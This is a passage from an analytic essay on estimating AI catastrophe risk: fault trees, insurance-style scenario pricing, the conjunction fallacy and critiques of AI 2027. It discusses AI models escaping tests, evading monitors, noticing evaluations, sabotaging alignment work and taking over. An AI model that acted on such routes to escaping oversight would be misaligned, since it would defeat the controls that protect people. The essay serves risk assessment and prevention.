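The invented probabilities for a single test are 0.2 for L, 0.05 for F, 0.03 for V, 0.01 for E and 0.1 each for M and S. We assume for now that the failures are independent and that the model always uses an opening if there is one.

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event and would no longer be enough if any one of them were missing. To find the minimal cut sets, take each way of getting out and pair it with each way of not being stopped:

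| Minimal cut set | Probability | Blocked by removing the internet link? |
|---|---|---|
| L, F, M | 0.10% | Yes |
| L, F, S | 0.10% | Yes |
| L, V, M | 0.06% | Yes |
| L, V, S | 0.06% | Yes |
| E, M | 0.10% | No |
| E, S | 0.10% | No |

The probabilities add up to 0.52%. This slightly overstates the chance of the top event, because several combinations can occur in the same test. The exact figure is 0.49%, or about one test in 200.

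L appears in four of the six sets. If the company physically disconnects the test computers from the internet, it blocks all four and the probability falls to 0.19%. A perfect monitor would block only three sets and leave 0.26%. Keeping the model's programs off office computers would block the two sets that the disconnection leaves open. (A full ranking of these measures would also need their costs and some estimate of how well each works in practice.)

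The company would be wrong to predict damage in any particular test, but it has learned where to put a safeguard. The six combinations follow from the logic of the tree alone, so removing the internet link blocks four of them even if every probability in the table is wrong. A scenario can therefore guide prevention to some extent before anyone agrees on how likely it is, provided that the tree is right.

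### The scenarios missing from the list

A tree contains only the failures that somebody has thought of. Critics raised this problem with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report that used both kinds of tree on a large scale. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase the critics as saying that the real list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the accidents to worry about are the ones the analysts missed.

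Kaplan and Garrick agree that the list is incomplete. They add a category called "other" for all unlisted scenarios and estimate its frequency from the evidence, as they do for listed scenarios. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that no accident in this category has happened yet, because any that had would be on the list.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much years without an unlisted accident should lower the estimated accident rate. Suppose an analyst's initial estimate is one unlisted accident per 10 years of reactor operation, with uncertainty that follows an exponential distribution. After 90 more years of operation without such an accident, the estimate falls to one per 100 years. The calculation assumes that the reactors in those years resemble the reactors in question. The years without an AI catastrophe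 involved weaker systems than the ones people fear, so they lower the estimated risk by a smaller, unknown amount.

Kaplan and Garrick also deny that an incomplete list of scenarios is a reason not to build reactors, because any alternative will have unlisted scenarios too. This is a fair reply to someone who demands a complete list. But the "other" category need not be the same size for every option, and it is probably larger for a machine that nobody has built yet than for a coal-fired power station.

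Kaplan describes a more active way to list scenarios, which he found in a Russian theory of invention. Analysts ask how they would make something go wrong if they wanted to, instead of asking what could go wrong.

### Pricing an invented bombing

American insurers already estimate losses from a hypothetical catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example from the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. The program's 2024 request for data describes a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium in the centre of Atlanta. It specifies the street corner, the hour, the amount of explosive, the wind and the neighbourhoods in the path of the dust. Insurers must estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and medical claims by workers. No such bombing has happened anywhere, and the date in the request, 19 September 2023, had already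 passed. The insurers supply the loss, x, for a given scenario, s, and don't have to say whether the attack will occur.

Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI, but repeatedly and with probabilities. Under their proposal, an agency writes a detailed account of a catastrophe and sends it to underwriters, the specialists who price insurance. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency combines their estimates with those from past events, publishes the account and the new total, and starts on the next account.

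The mathematical model behind the proposal classifies every catastrophe as unimagined, imagined or observed, and events move only in that order. Each round of writing moves an event from unimagined to imagined, and the model assumes that nobody forgets what has been imagined.

Losses follow a *compound Poisson process*. Catastrophes occur randomly and independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per year. Each causes a loss of random size with mean ξ, so the expected loss per year is λ × ξ.

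In an invented example, two catastrophes in 20 years have cost $3 billion and $5 billion. The estimated rate is 2/20 = 0.1 per year and the mean loss is $4 billion, so the expected loss is $0.4 billion a year. The agency describes a catastrophe that has never happened, and the underwriters judge that it would occur once in 100 years and cost $50 billion. This adds 0.01 × $50 billion = $0.5 billion a year, bringing the combined estimate to $0.9 billion a year.

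Now consider an analyst who does no organised speculation and picks up only a share π of the imagined risk, by chance or from casual reading. Compared with the combined estimate, that analyst's error is

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

for each type of imagined catastrophe, added up over all the types. If π is 0.2, the error here is −0.8 × 0.5 = −$0.4 billion, and the analyst reports $0.5 billion a year instead of $0.9 billion. An analyst who looks only at past events has π = 0 and reports $0.4 billion. Carpenter and colleagues connect this with what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst thing that can.

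They also want different people to write the scenarios and estimate how often they would happen. An agency that sets out to imagine catastrophes may produce some that are horrifying and almost impossible. Underwriters who didn't help write them can be sceptical and assign them a very low frequency. At the AI Futures Project, by contrast, the same people wrote the *AI 2027* story and published the forecasts of when superhuman AI would arrive.

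Separating the underwriters from the writers helps only if the underwriters are calmer. Carpenter and colleagues consider the case where they are not, and an inflated estimate pushes the total past the point where a regulator would delay or prohibit AI. This is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute a bad one.

### What the result depends on

The bias formula compares the unimaginative analyst's estimate with the combined estimate, which may itself be far from the true risk. Suppose the imagined catastrophe would really occur once in 1,000 years, not once in 100. The true expected loss is then $0.45 billion a year, so the analyst's estimate of $0.5 billion is nearly right, while the agency's estimate of $0.9 billion is twice the true figure. Omitting any positive imagined loss lowers the total, and the formula gives the size of the difference, but it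 can't show that the larger total is more accurate.

That requires the underwriters' estimates to be roughly right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume they average out to zero, and they acknowledge that estimates for an imagined catastrophe can't be checked against reality. The assumption is fairly reasonable for a car bomb, since insurers know what buildings cost and have paid claims after explosions, but it is much harder to defend for an AI takeover.

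The model also assumes that writers and underwriters are independent. Carpenter and colleagues think this is plausible for the terrorism programme, but people who write about AI catastrophe and people qualified to price it may well have read the same papers and worked at the same companies.

They expect real catastrophes to break the Poisson pattern too. Attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new method, and damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. They think their main conclusion holds despite such correlations. A misaligned AI system poses a different problem, because it might learn which scenarios people have prepared for and choose something else. They therefore suggest keeping some of the speculation private, though their basic procedure involves publishing every account.

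Extinction does not fit the model well. A Poisson process allows catastrophes to recur, while extinction can happen only once. At a rate of 0.01 per year, the expected number of events in 50 years is 0.5, but the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. The model also needs a finite average loss, and there is no agreed way to value the loss of everyone. Carpenter and colleagues warn against assigning an infinite loss to one imagined event, which would let that event outweigh every benefit of AI.

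The Atlanta scenario is also limited as a guide to prevention because it begins with the explosion and leaves out how the attackers obtained the caesium and who might have noticed. An insurer estimating claims does not need those details. For prevention, Carpenter and colleagues require a scenario to include at least one step where a different action would have avoided the loss. In their example, a terrorist asks an AI system for help making a nerve agent, gets into a laboratory and attacks the New York subway. A rule that such a request triggers a check on laboratories and their suppliers could stop the plot before the attack. A scenario that goes straight from a powerful AI to a dead population does not show planners where they could intervene.

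### What AI risk modellers cannot yet do

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues, including Lohn, report on a workshop of 22 experts and review the methods available for AI. They concentrate on catastrophic misuse, mainly cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on some forms of loss of control. They think the nuclear industry's methods need considerable adaptation because they assume engineers can specify most failures in advance, whereas general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings.

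Modellers have no objective test for whether they have included enough scenarios. Since they can examine only a small part of what might go wrong, many of their totals are in effect lower bounds. Jackson and colleagues think a lower bound can help to compare safeguards or find the dominant pathways, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe. A company that adds up the risk of ten scenarios may get a small total because it chose low-risk scenarios.

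Modellers also struggle with correlated failures. Five uncertain quantities form 10 pairs that might be correlated, and 10 quantities form 45, so most current models assume the quantities are independent. Jackson and colleagues doubt that assumption for AI, because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection.

A safeguard that looks like a second barrier may add little protection if the capability that defeats the first also defeats it. Suppose, in the invented fault tree above, that when the model can exploit a flaw in the isolation software, it also hides from the monitor 80% of the time instead of 10%. The probability of damage then rises from 0.49% to 0.88%, with the other figures unchanged.

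The models' results are also hard to check. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes in these models have not happened, and people build the models partly to prevent them. The workshop offered only partial substitutes, such as testing whether small changes in an input overturn the conclusion, or building several models and comparing their results. Two models may give different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same safeguard first, which Jackson and colleagues regard as useful evidence in itself.

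The inputs are weak too. Tests of AI systems can show that a capability exists, but not how often someone would use it or with what result. Modellers rely on expert judgement for those estimates, and few experts know both AI and the field in which the threat arises. Some researchers have tried using language models in place of the experts. Jackson and colleagues point out that asking AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems is circular, particularly if the more capable ones can tell when someone is evaluating them.

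According to Jackson and colleagues, the code of practice under the EU AI Act already asks its signatories to carry out both systemic risk estimation and systemic risk modelling. The modelling measure applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. It calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is. They describe risk modelling as building scenarios that trace the causal path from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each path is. A provider that followed their description would have to write scenarios, but would find no accepted standard for how many to write or how to quantify their likelihood and severity.

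### Routes with and without a prior catastrophe

Anyone estimating x must first say which end state they mean. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of failure modes, Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) distinguish three: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation that some people survive, and permanent human disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but can never regain influence over the long-term future. They don't estimate the probability of these outcomes, but aim to lay out the steps each would require.

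In one sequence, an AI system, or people using one, does something dangerous. This has serious effects, which spread despite attempts to stop them and cause a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. The catastrophe becomes existential only if people also fail to preserve or rebuild what they need, and this last step needs a separate argument. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and some might survive even an unprecedented disaster, so a scenario that ends with a war or the collapse of the world economy stops short of extinction.

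Permanent disempowerment can also happen without an acute disaster, as in the gradual loss of control described earlier. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone does not prove permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to overrule the systems and the institutions needed to replace them. Anyone arguing that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain why people could no longer use either.

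Each step on either route needs its own evidence. Proof that an AI system can break out of a test, as OpenAI's models did in July, supports an early step in the catastrophe sequence but doesn't show that the later ones would follow. In a fault tree, an AND gate joins the steps within a route and an OR gate joins the alternative routes, so blocking one essential step blocks its own route but not the others. Stockpiles, shelters and emergency shutdowns might interrupt the catastrophe sequence, but they would do little against a slow transfer of authority, because there would be no emergency to respond to. Preventing that transfer requires measures that keep human decisions reversible.

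The method that Carpenter and colleagues propose also does not capture the slow route. They divide each risk into sudden jumps and gradual change, and their procedure revises only the estimates of the jumps. A ministry that hands over its decisions one at a time may never cause a jump, and an underwriter may have no date on which to record a loss. To include such a scenario in a risk analysis as a triplet, someone would first have to decide how to measure the damage, perhaps by how many decisions people could still take back and how long that would take.

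## Why detailed stories seem more likely than they are

Kaplan and Garrick put a scenario's probability in its own column, but the person who estimates it has usually read the story first. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that the story affects the estimate. People tend to judge a course of events more likely when it is described in more detail, even though added detail can never raise its probability.

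The rule is that two events cannot both happen more often than one of them happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A person who judges the combination more probable than one of its parts commits the *conjunction fallacy*.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Both groups chose from the same nine answers, ranging from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

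The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Any future that contains both events contains a suspension, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first, but it was more than three times as high. The forecasters made a smaller error of the same kind when they gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

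*Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the result can't be explained by the first group reading "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one of the two statements. A better objection is that the mention of Poland reminded the second group of a way for relations to collapse that the first group had overlooked. In that case, 0.47% might be the more sensible figure and 0.14% too low. The two averages still can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is closer to the truth. A detailed story can help people notice a possibility they had missed, but it can also make an event seem more likely than it is, and it's hard for them to tell which has happened.

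Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is, given its cause, than to judge how likely both are. Suppose the chance of an invasion is 1% and the chance of a suspension of diplomatic relations after an invasion is 40%. The chance of both is then 0.4%, but someone thinking of the 40% will tend to overestimate it. Readers of a long scenario can make this mistake at every step. Once they have accepted that Agent-4 is misaligned, its sabotage of the alignment work seems natural, and they may forget that the misalignment was only one possibility.

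Adding a motive to a scenario can make it seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to rank the likelihood of possible findings of a police investigation into a secretive businessman. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. Other students saw a version in which he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". This version covers fewer possible murders, but 50% ranked it above drug addiction.

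They also found a way to reduce the error. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of the students gave the second group a higher figure. The error rate fell to 25% when they asked how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% when students first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. A reader of an AI scenario can use the same method by imagining 100 futures, estimating in how many a rival steals a company's model, and then estimating in how many of those the theft starts a race. This prevents the logical error, but the reader still needs a basis for the estimates.

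### Imagining outcomes and listing them

Imagining an outcome can make people more confident in it, even if they hear no causes or motives. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Explaining the imagined result as well made little difference to students' predictions. Carroll concluded that people judge an event more likely when it becomes easier to imagine.

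The effect was less consistent in a second experiment, in which 93 students made predictions about a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record. Still, when Thomas Larsen says he finds it very easy to imagine an AI tricking someone into releasing a virus, that may be partly because he has imagined it often.

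Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, later developed *support theory*, which says that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, "a catastrophe caused by AI" describes the same event as "a catastrophe caused by an AI-designed virus, an attack on power grids, a takeover by a misaligned system, or anything else involving AI." According to the theory, people will tend to give the second, *unpacked* description a higher probability, because each case brings to mind reasons it could happen. If they judge the cases one at a time, their estimates will tend to add up to more than the probability they would give the whole.

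Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political forecasts from experts for almost twenty years, saw a strong effect of this kind in the scenario exercises he describes in *Expert Political Judgment*. In one exercise, which Collins summarises in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada around the time of a Quebec referendum on independence. At first their probabilities for the mutually exclusive outcomes added up to 1.0, as they should. After the experts worked through combinations of separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

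The effect was worst for the experts Tetlock calls "foxes", who draw on many small ideas and distrust grand ones. Their totals averaged 2.09, although in the rest of his study they forecast better than the "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere. According to *Mind Wide Open*, another account of the book, the exercise led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen, and foxes who specialised in the topic were the most susceptible. Scenario consultants sell similar exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence.

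Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 does not correct the inflated estimate. Suppose an expert begins with 0.8 for a united Canada and 0.2 for a break-up. After thinking through several kinds of break-up, the expert gives them a combined 1.29 but leaves the united Canada at 0.8, for a total of 2.09. (These figures are invented to match the foxes' total.) Dividing everything by 2.09 restores a total of 1, but the chance of a break-up is still 0.62, up from 0.2. Tetlock's foxes did rescale, and Collins reports that their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

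### Training forecasters

A later experiment, in which Tetlock also took part, is more encouraging about using scenarios in a disciplined way than his exercises, which might suggest that anyone who needs accurate forecasts should avoid them. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the Good Judgment Project, one of five university groups that competed in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to training in scenarios, training in probability, or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

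The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1, the mistake Tetlock's experts had made. The probability course taught people to start from *reference classes* (sets of similar past cases), average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and for ignoring how common an event usually is.

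Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event 90% and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. A score of 0 is perfect, and 2 is the worst possible.

In the first year, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with none, and people with probability training did better still. Among those who worked alone, the average score in the first week of a question (lower is better) was 0.44 without training, 0.41 after the scenario course and 0.40 after the probability course. Midway through a question, the scores were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.36. Only probability training continued into the second year of the experiment. However, Collins's *Better forecasting* puts the improvement from both kinds of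 training at around 10%, so it's unclear how much better the probability course was.

None of this tests how reading someone else's gripping story affects people. The tournament's questions were also easier to match with past cases than questions about superintelligence. Forecasters had to say, for example, whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date, and questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. Someone estimating the chance of an AI takeover can't look up how often such takeovers have happened, and people who try to choose a reference class disagree about what belongs in it.

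### Fiction in security policy

Officials have good reason to commission scenarios. Before 11 September 2001, American agencies had warnings that attackers might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, uses this case to show what can go wrong when planners treat small probabilities as zero. Some planners have responded with *possibilistic thinking*, which focuses on how bad an event would be, regardless of its probability.

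Montgomery and Nelson object that people still form impressions of how likely a scenario is even when nobody asks for a number. They expect, based on research on the conjunction fallacy, that an AI scenario will seem more likely the more vivid it is and the more events it contains. Fear makes this worse, because frightened people tend to confuse being vulnerable to something with being likely to suffer it. An agency that asks for one particular scenario may also *anchor* on it, keeping its later estimates too close to its first impression.

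For example, Nancy Kanwisher found that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. She argues that planning for it encouraged governments to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental war more likely.

Montgomery and Nelson want officials to keep using fiction. They praise Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack. The exercise showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash. Those weaknesses were real however unlikely the attack was, so the exercise was useful even to someone who rejected its premise.

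To keep scenarios under control, they recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future", without heroic assumptions about technology or how well organisations will use it. This is sensible because every departure from the present is another thing that has to come true. But it works less well for a technology that changes quickly. In 2020, a story in which a company's AI models got out of a test and broke into another company's systems would probably have looked like a heroic assumption, and by July 2026 it had happened. They also advise against assuming that humanity will soon reach the "singularity". A planner who follows that advice will never examine the scenarios that worry Coxon and Soares, even to find out where those scenarios fail.

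### Many steps or many routes

Montgomery and Nelson also complain that AI security scenarios require so many leaps of faith that pointing out their errors has become a satirical pastime. Critics often make this argument with arithmetic. If a catastrophe requires ten steps and each has a probability of 0.8, the probability of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader could find every step believable and still have to conclude that the story probably won't happen.

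Defenders reply that this treats the steps as unrelated. The correct calculation takes each step given the ones before it:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and A₁₀) = P(A₁) × P(A₂|A₁) × P(A₃|A₁ and A₂) × …

Suppose the first three steps have a probability of 0.8 each and, once they have happened, the remaining seven have a probability of 0.97 each. The story's probability is then 0.8³ × 0.97⁷, or about 41%. These numbers could be reasonable if the later steps mostly follow from one situation. For example, if AI systems already do most AI research, nobody can follow their work, and the company depends on the results, then several further losses of control may come almost automatically.

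Earlier steps can also make later ones less likely. If the first three steps frighten governments into acting, the probability of each of the other seven might fall to 0.6, and the story's probability would be 0.8³ × 0.6⁷, or about 1.4%. The three calculations give 11%, 41% and 1.4%, even though they use the same probabilities for the first three steps. Counting the steps therefore settles very little, and the two sides need to argue about how the earlier steps would affect the later ones. Defenders should be careful here, because a well-told story makes each step feel as if it follows from the last. An estimate of 0.97 needs a reason that is convincing without the story.

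When critics multiply the probabilities of a scenario's steps, they should also leave out any step the ending doesn't need. In *AI 2027* a committee votes 6–4 and China steals a model, but a misaligned system could take over after a 7–3 vote or without any theft. Including the probabilities of such details gives the probability of the exact story, which nobody claims is high.

The other reply to the critics, made in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is that many different sequences of events lead to the same outcome. For example, if six mutually exclusive stories each have a probability of 3%, the probability that one of them happens is 18%.

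Tversky and Kahneman's work gives this reply some support. They warn that people who judge by scenarios favour outcomes that come from a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. A company's account of how it will keep its AI safe is also a chain of likely steps. If it relies on ten independent safeguards that all have to work, and each works with a probability of 0.97, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. A critic who multiplies the steps in a catastrophe story should do the same with the reassuring one. (If the safeguards are backups for one another, the sum is different, because then all of them would have to fail.)

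Listing routes is also how Tetlock's experts ended up with totals above 1. Someone who reads six vivid extinction stories may give each one 3% when 1% would be fairer, for a total of 18% instead of 6%. One precaution is to also write out six ways in which people avoid catastrophe, and make the probabilities of all twelve stories, plus a category for everything else, add up to 100%. It also helps to look for steps that the routes share. If all six catastrophes require superintelligence this decade, a reader who halves the probability of that step should cut the total from 18% to 9%, however much the stories differ after it.

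### How *AI 2027* has held up

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*. The critique covers only an early step in the story, the arrival of "superhuman coders". These are AI systems that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The critique focuses more on how little evidence supports this step than on the number of steps in the story.

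The model uses *time horizons*, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that a system succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The authors gave roughly 40% of their probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so all the doublings there could ever be take

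4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. When another reader changed that value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for superhuman coders was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Titotal accepts that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation for a few years, but thought the reasons given for preferring this curve to others were weak.

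METR's data had only 11 points, too few to show which curve was right. The critic titotal fitted two curves that matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one had gone to infinity while the other had reached a few months. A further comparison used six curves, each with some argument in its favour, and they predicted superhuman coders at dates from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. The critique describes *AI 2027* as one narrow slice of what could happen.

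It also suggests that the story spread so widely because it came with research that looked rigorous. If so, charts and parameters may have made the story more credible, much as narrative detail does. One part of the write-up fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the fitted curve had informed those dates. At first titotal called the presentation a falsehood, then apologised after finding that a table had listed the chosen dates. He still thought the presentation gave the wrong impression.

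Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several of them. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, though they later added that the corrections might move their median date significantly. Lifland had revised the model before titotal finished writing. The revision allowed for uncertainty about the 10% figure and made his estimates about two years later, with a median of 2030 in the version he preferred. In titotal's view, most of the objections still applied.

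Events since then have matched the story more closely than the critique might suggest. In 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. It later said "more like 75%". The project was grading its own work, but some of the comparison is easy to check. It had predicted that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on a test of basic computer tasks and 85% on a test of fixing software. Leading scores that summer were around 60% and 75%.

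In the scenario, Agent-4 arrives in September 2027, 29 months after the scenario was published in April 2025. At 65% of that pace, the same progress would take about 45 months, until around the end of 2028. At 75%, it would take about 39 months, until mid-2028. These estimates are crude because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI systems take over the research, and the grades for 2025 can't confirm a speed-up that was due later. By either estimate, a government would still have little time to prepare.

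These grades can change the probability of the whole story. In the ten-step example, suppose the first three steps have happened. A reader who gave every step 0.8 should go from 11% to 0.8⁷, or about 21%. A reader who gave the first three steps 0.8 and the other seven 0.97 should go from 41% to about 81%. Both estimates roughly double, but the readers disagree as much as before about the remaining steps.

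The grades are even less useful for judging which ending is more likely. *AI 2027* follows a single history until the committee's decision in autumn 2027, so both endings predict the same 2025. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the evidence. Here that ratio is exactly 1, so the grades leave the odds unchanged.

For catastrophe in general, the ratio might not be exactly 1, because fast progress leaves less time to solve alignment. Suppose a reader starts at 20% for catastrophe and thinks the observed pace of progress had a probability of 0.6 if catastrophe is coming and 0.5 if it isn't. The new estimate is (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 23%. To change that estimate much more, the reader would need to learn whether training gives very capable systems goals that nobody intended, whether developers can detect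 those goals, and whether developers who detected them would give up a lead over a rival. A score on a software test is poor evidence about any of these.

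## Which possibilities are serious enough to act on

A government would want to know how the reader who moved from 20% to 23% arrived at the original 20%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can give a good answer, as they argued in 2024 in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If they are right, officials need some other way to tell serious possibilities from idle ones.

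### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that a government should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They think it owes people an explanation, especially when a policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. Their example is restricting open releases of AI models. An official who justifies that with a probability must be able to explain the probability, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster. They see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic.

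One way to estimate a risk is to generalise from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers in the same city, and the choice of dataset might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to classify, although Tetlock argues that even a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. People have compared extinction by AI to the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these comparisons whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

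Another way is to calculate from a theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often a catastrophic one occurs. No comparable theory covers technological progress and governments. Without one, even plentiful data may not help much. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, illustrates this with a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a neat curve. When he extended the curve to the death of the whole human population, it gave a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. He advises against taking this figure seriously. The data cover a thousandfold range of death tolls and the extension covers another ten-millionfold, so a slight bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

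The remaining way is to ask people to trust the forecaster's judgement, but forecasters disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on other questions, the median was 0.38%.

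Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' track records can't tell us whom to believe about rare events. Suppose forecasters F and G both know the true probability of everything they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. G's reports are wrong for only 1% of events, and on those F's expected advantage under a logarithmic scoring rule is roughly 0.01. Averaged over all events, the advantage is about 0.0001, which is tiny compared with the effect of luck. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each, or a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of seeing F score better.

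They conclude that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration in practice. That conclusion is too strong, because F and G forecast different events in their example, so chance affects their scores separately. If both answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, and around 100,000 questions would be enough to detect the exaggeration under either scoring rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, around 1,000 would be enough. An organisation could conceivably run such a test, but it wouldn't show that skill at forecasting rare floods carries over to superintelligence, so the lack of similar cases remains the more serious problem.

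They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. How a question is asked also affects the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction by AI as a percentage, and the median answer was 2%. When it gave the same group examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning and asked for a "1-in-X" chance, the median was 1 in 30 million. The second answer is 600,000 times smaller than the first, so, as titotal points out, at least one of them must be very wrong.

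### What unreliable estimates leave open

People who refuse to state a probability still rely on one. A minister who calls a risk negligible has at least a rough range in mind, but nobody else can examine it. Stating the numbers can expose inconsistencies. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AI catastrophe this century at one in a million, and the chance that an AI system will escape and evade shutdown for a month at 1%. The sceptic also says that such an escape would raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These estimates can't all be right, because the chance of catastrophe following an escape would be 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's total.

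This helps people argue, but it doesn't make any of the numbers accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of existential risk as an academic exercise and as an aid to private decisions, but they object to using them to justify public policy.

The policy advice in AI as Normal Technology is open to a similar objection. The paper tells governments not to restrict AI development and says that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how anyone could know that if the effects of restricting and not restricting are both uncertain. The claim is a conditional forecast about existential risk, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts the paper rejects. The reader agreed that policies should suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to help if the risk is high too.

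If we discard the estimates, we are left only with what Lohn calls ignorance, which justifies neither reassurance nor a high estimate. For example, titotal imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%, while the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

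Narayanan and Kapoor look only at reasons the estimates might be too high. They explain in a footnote that people who use high estimates to argue for limits on freedom carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable rule for judging a ban. But a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and who could also ask for a justification. The principle that policy needs a public justification doesn't settle which side has to give one first.

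### The concerned and the sceptical

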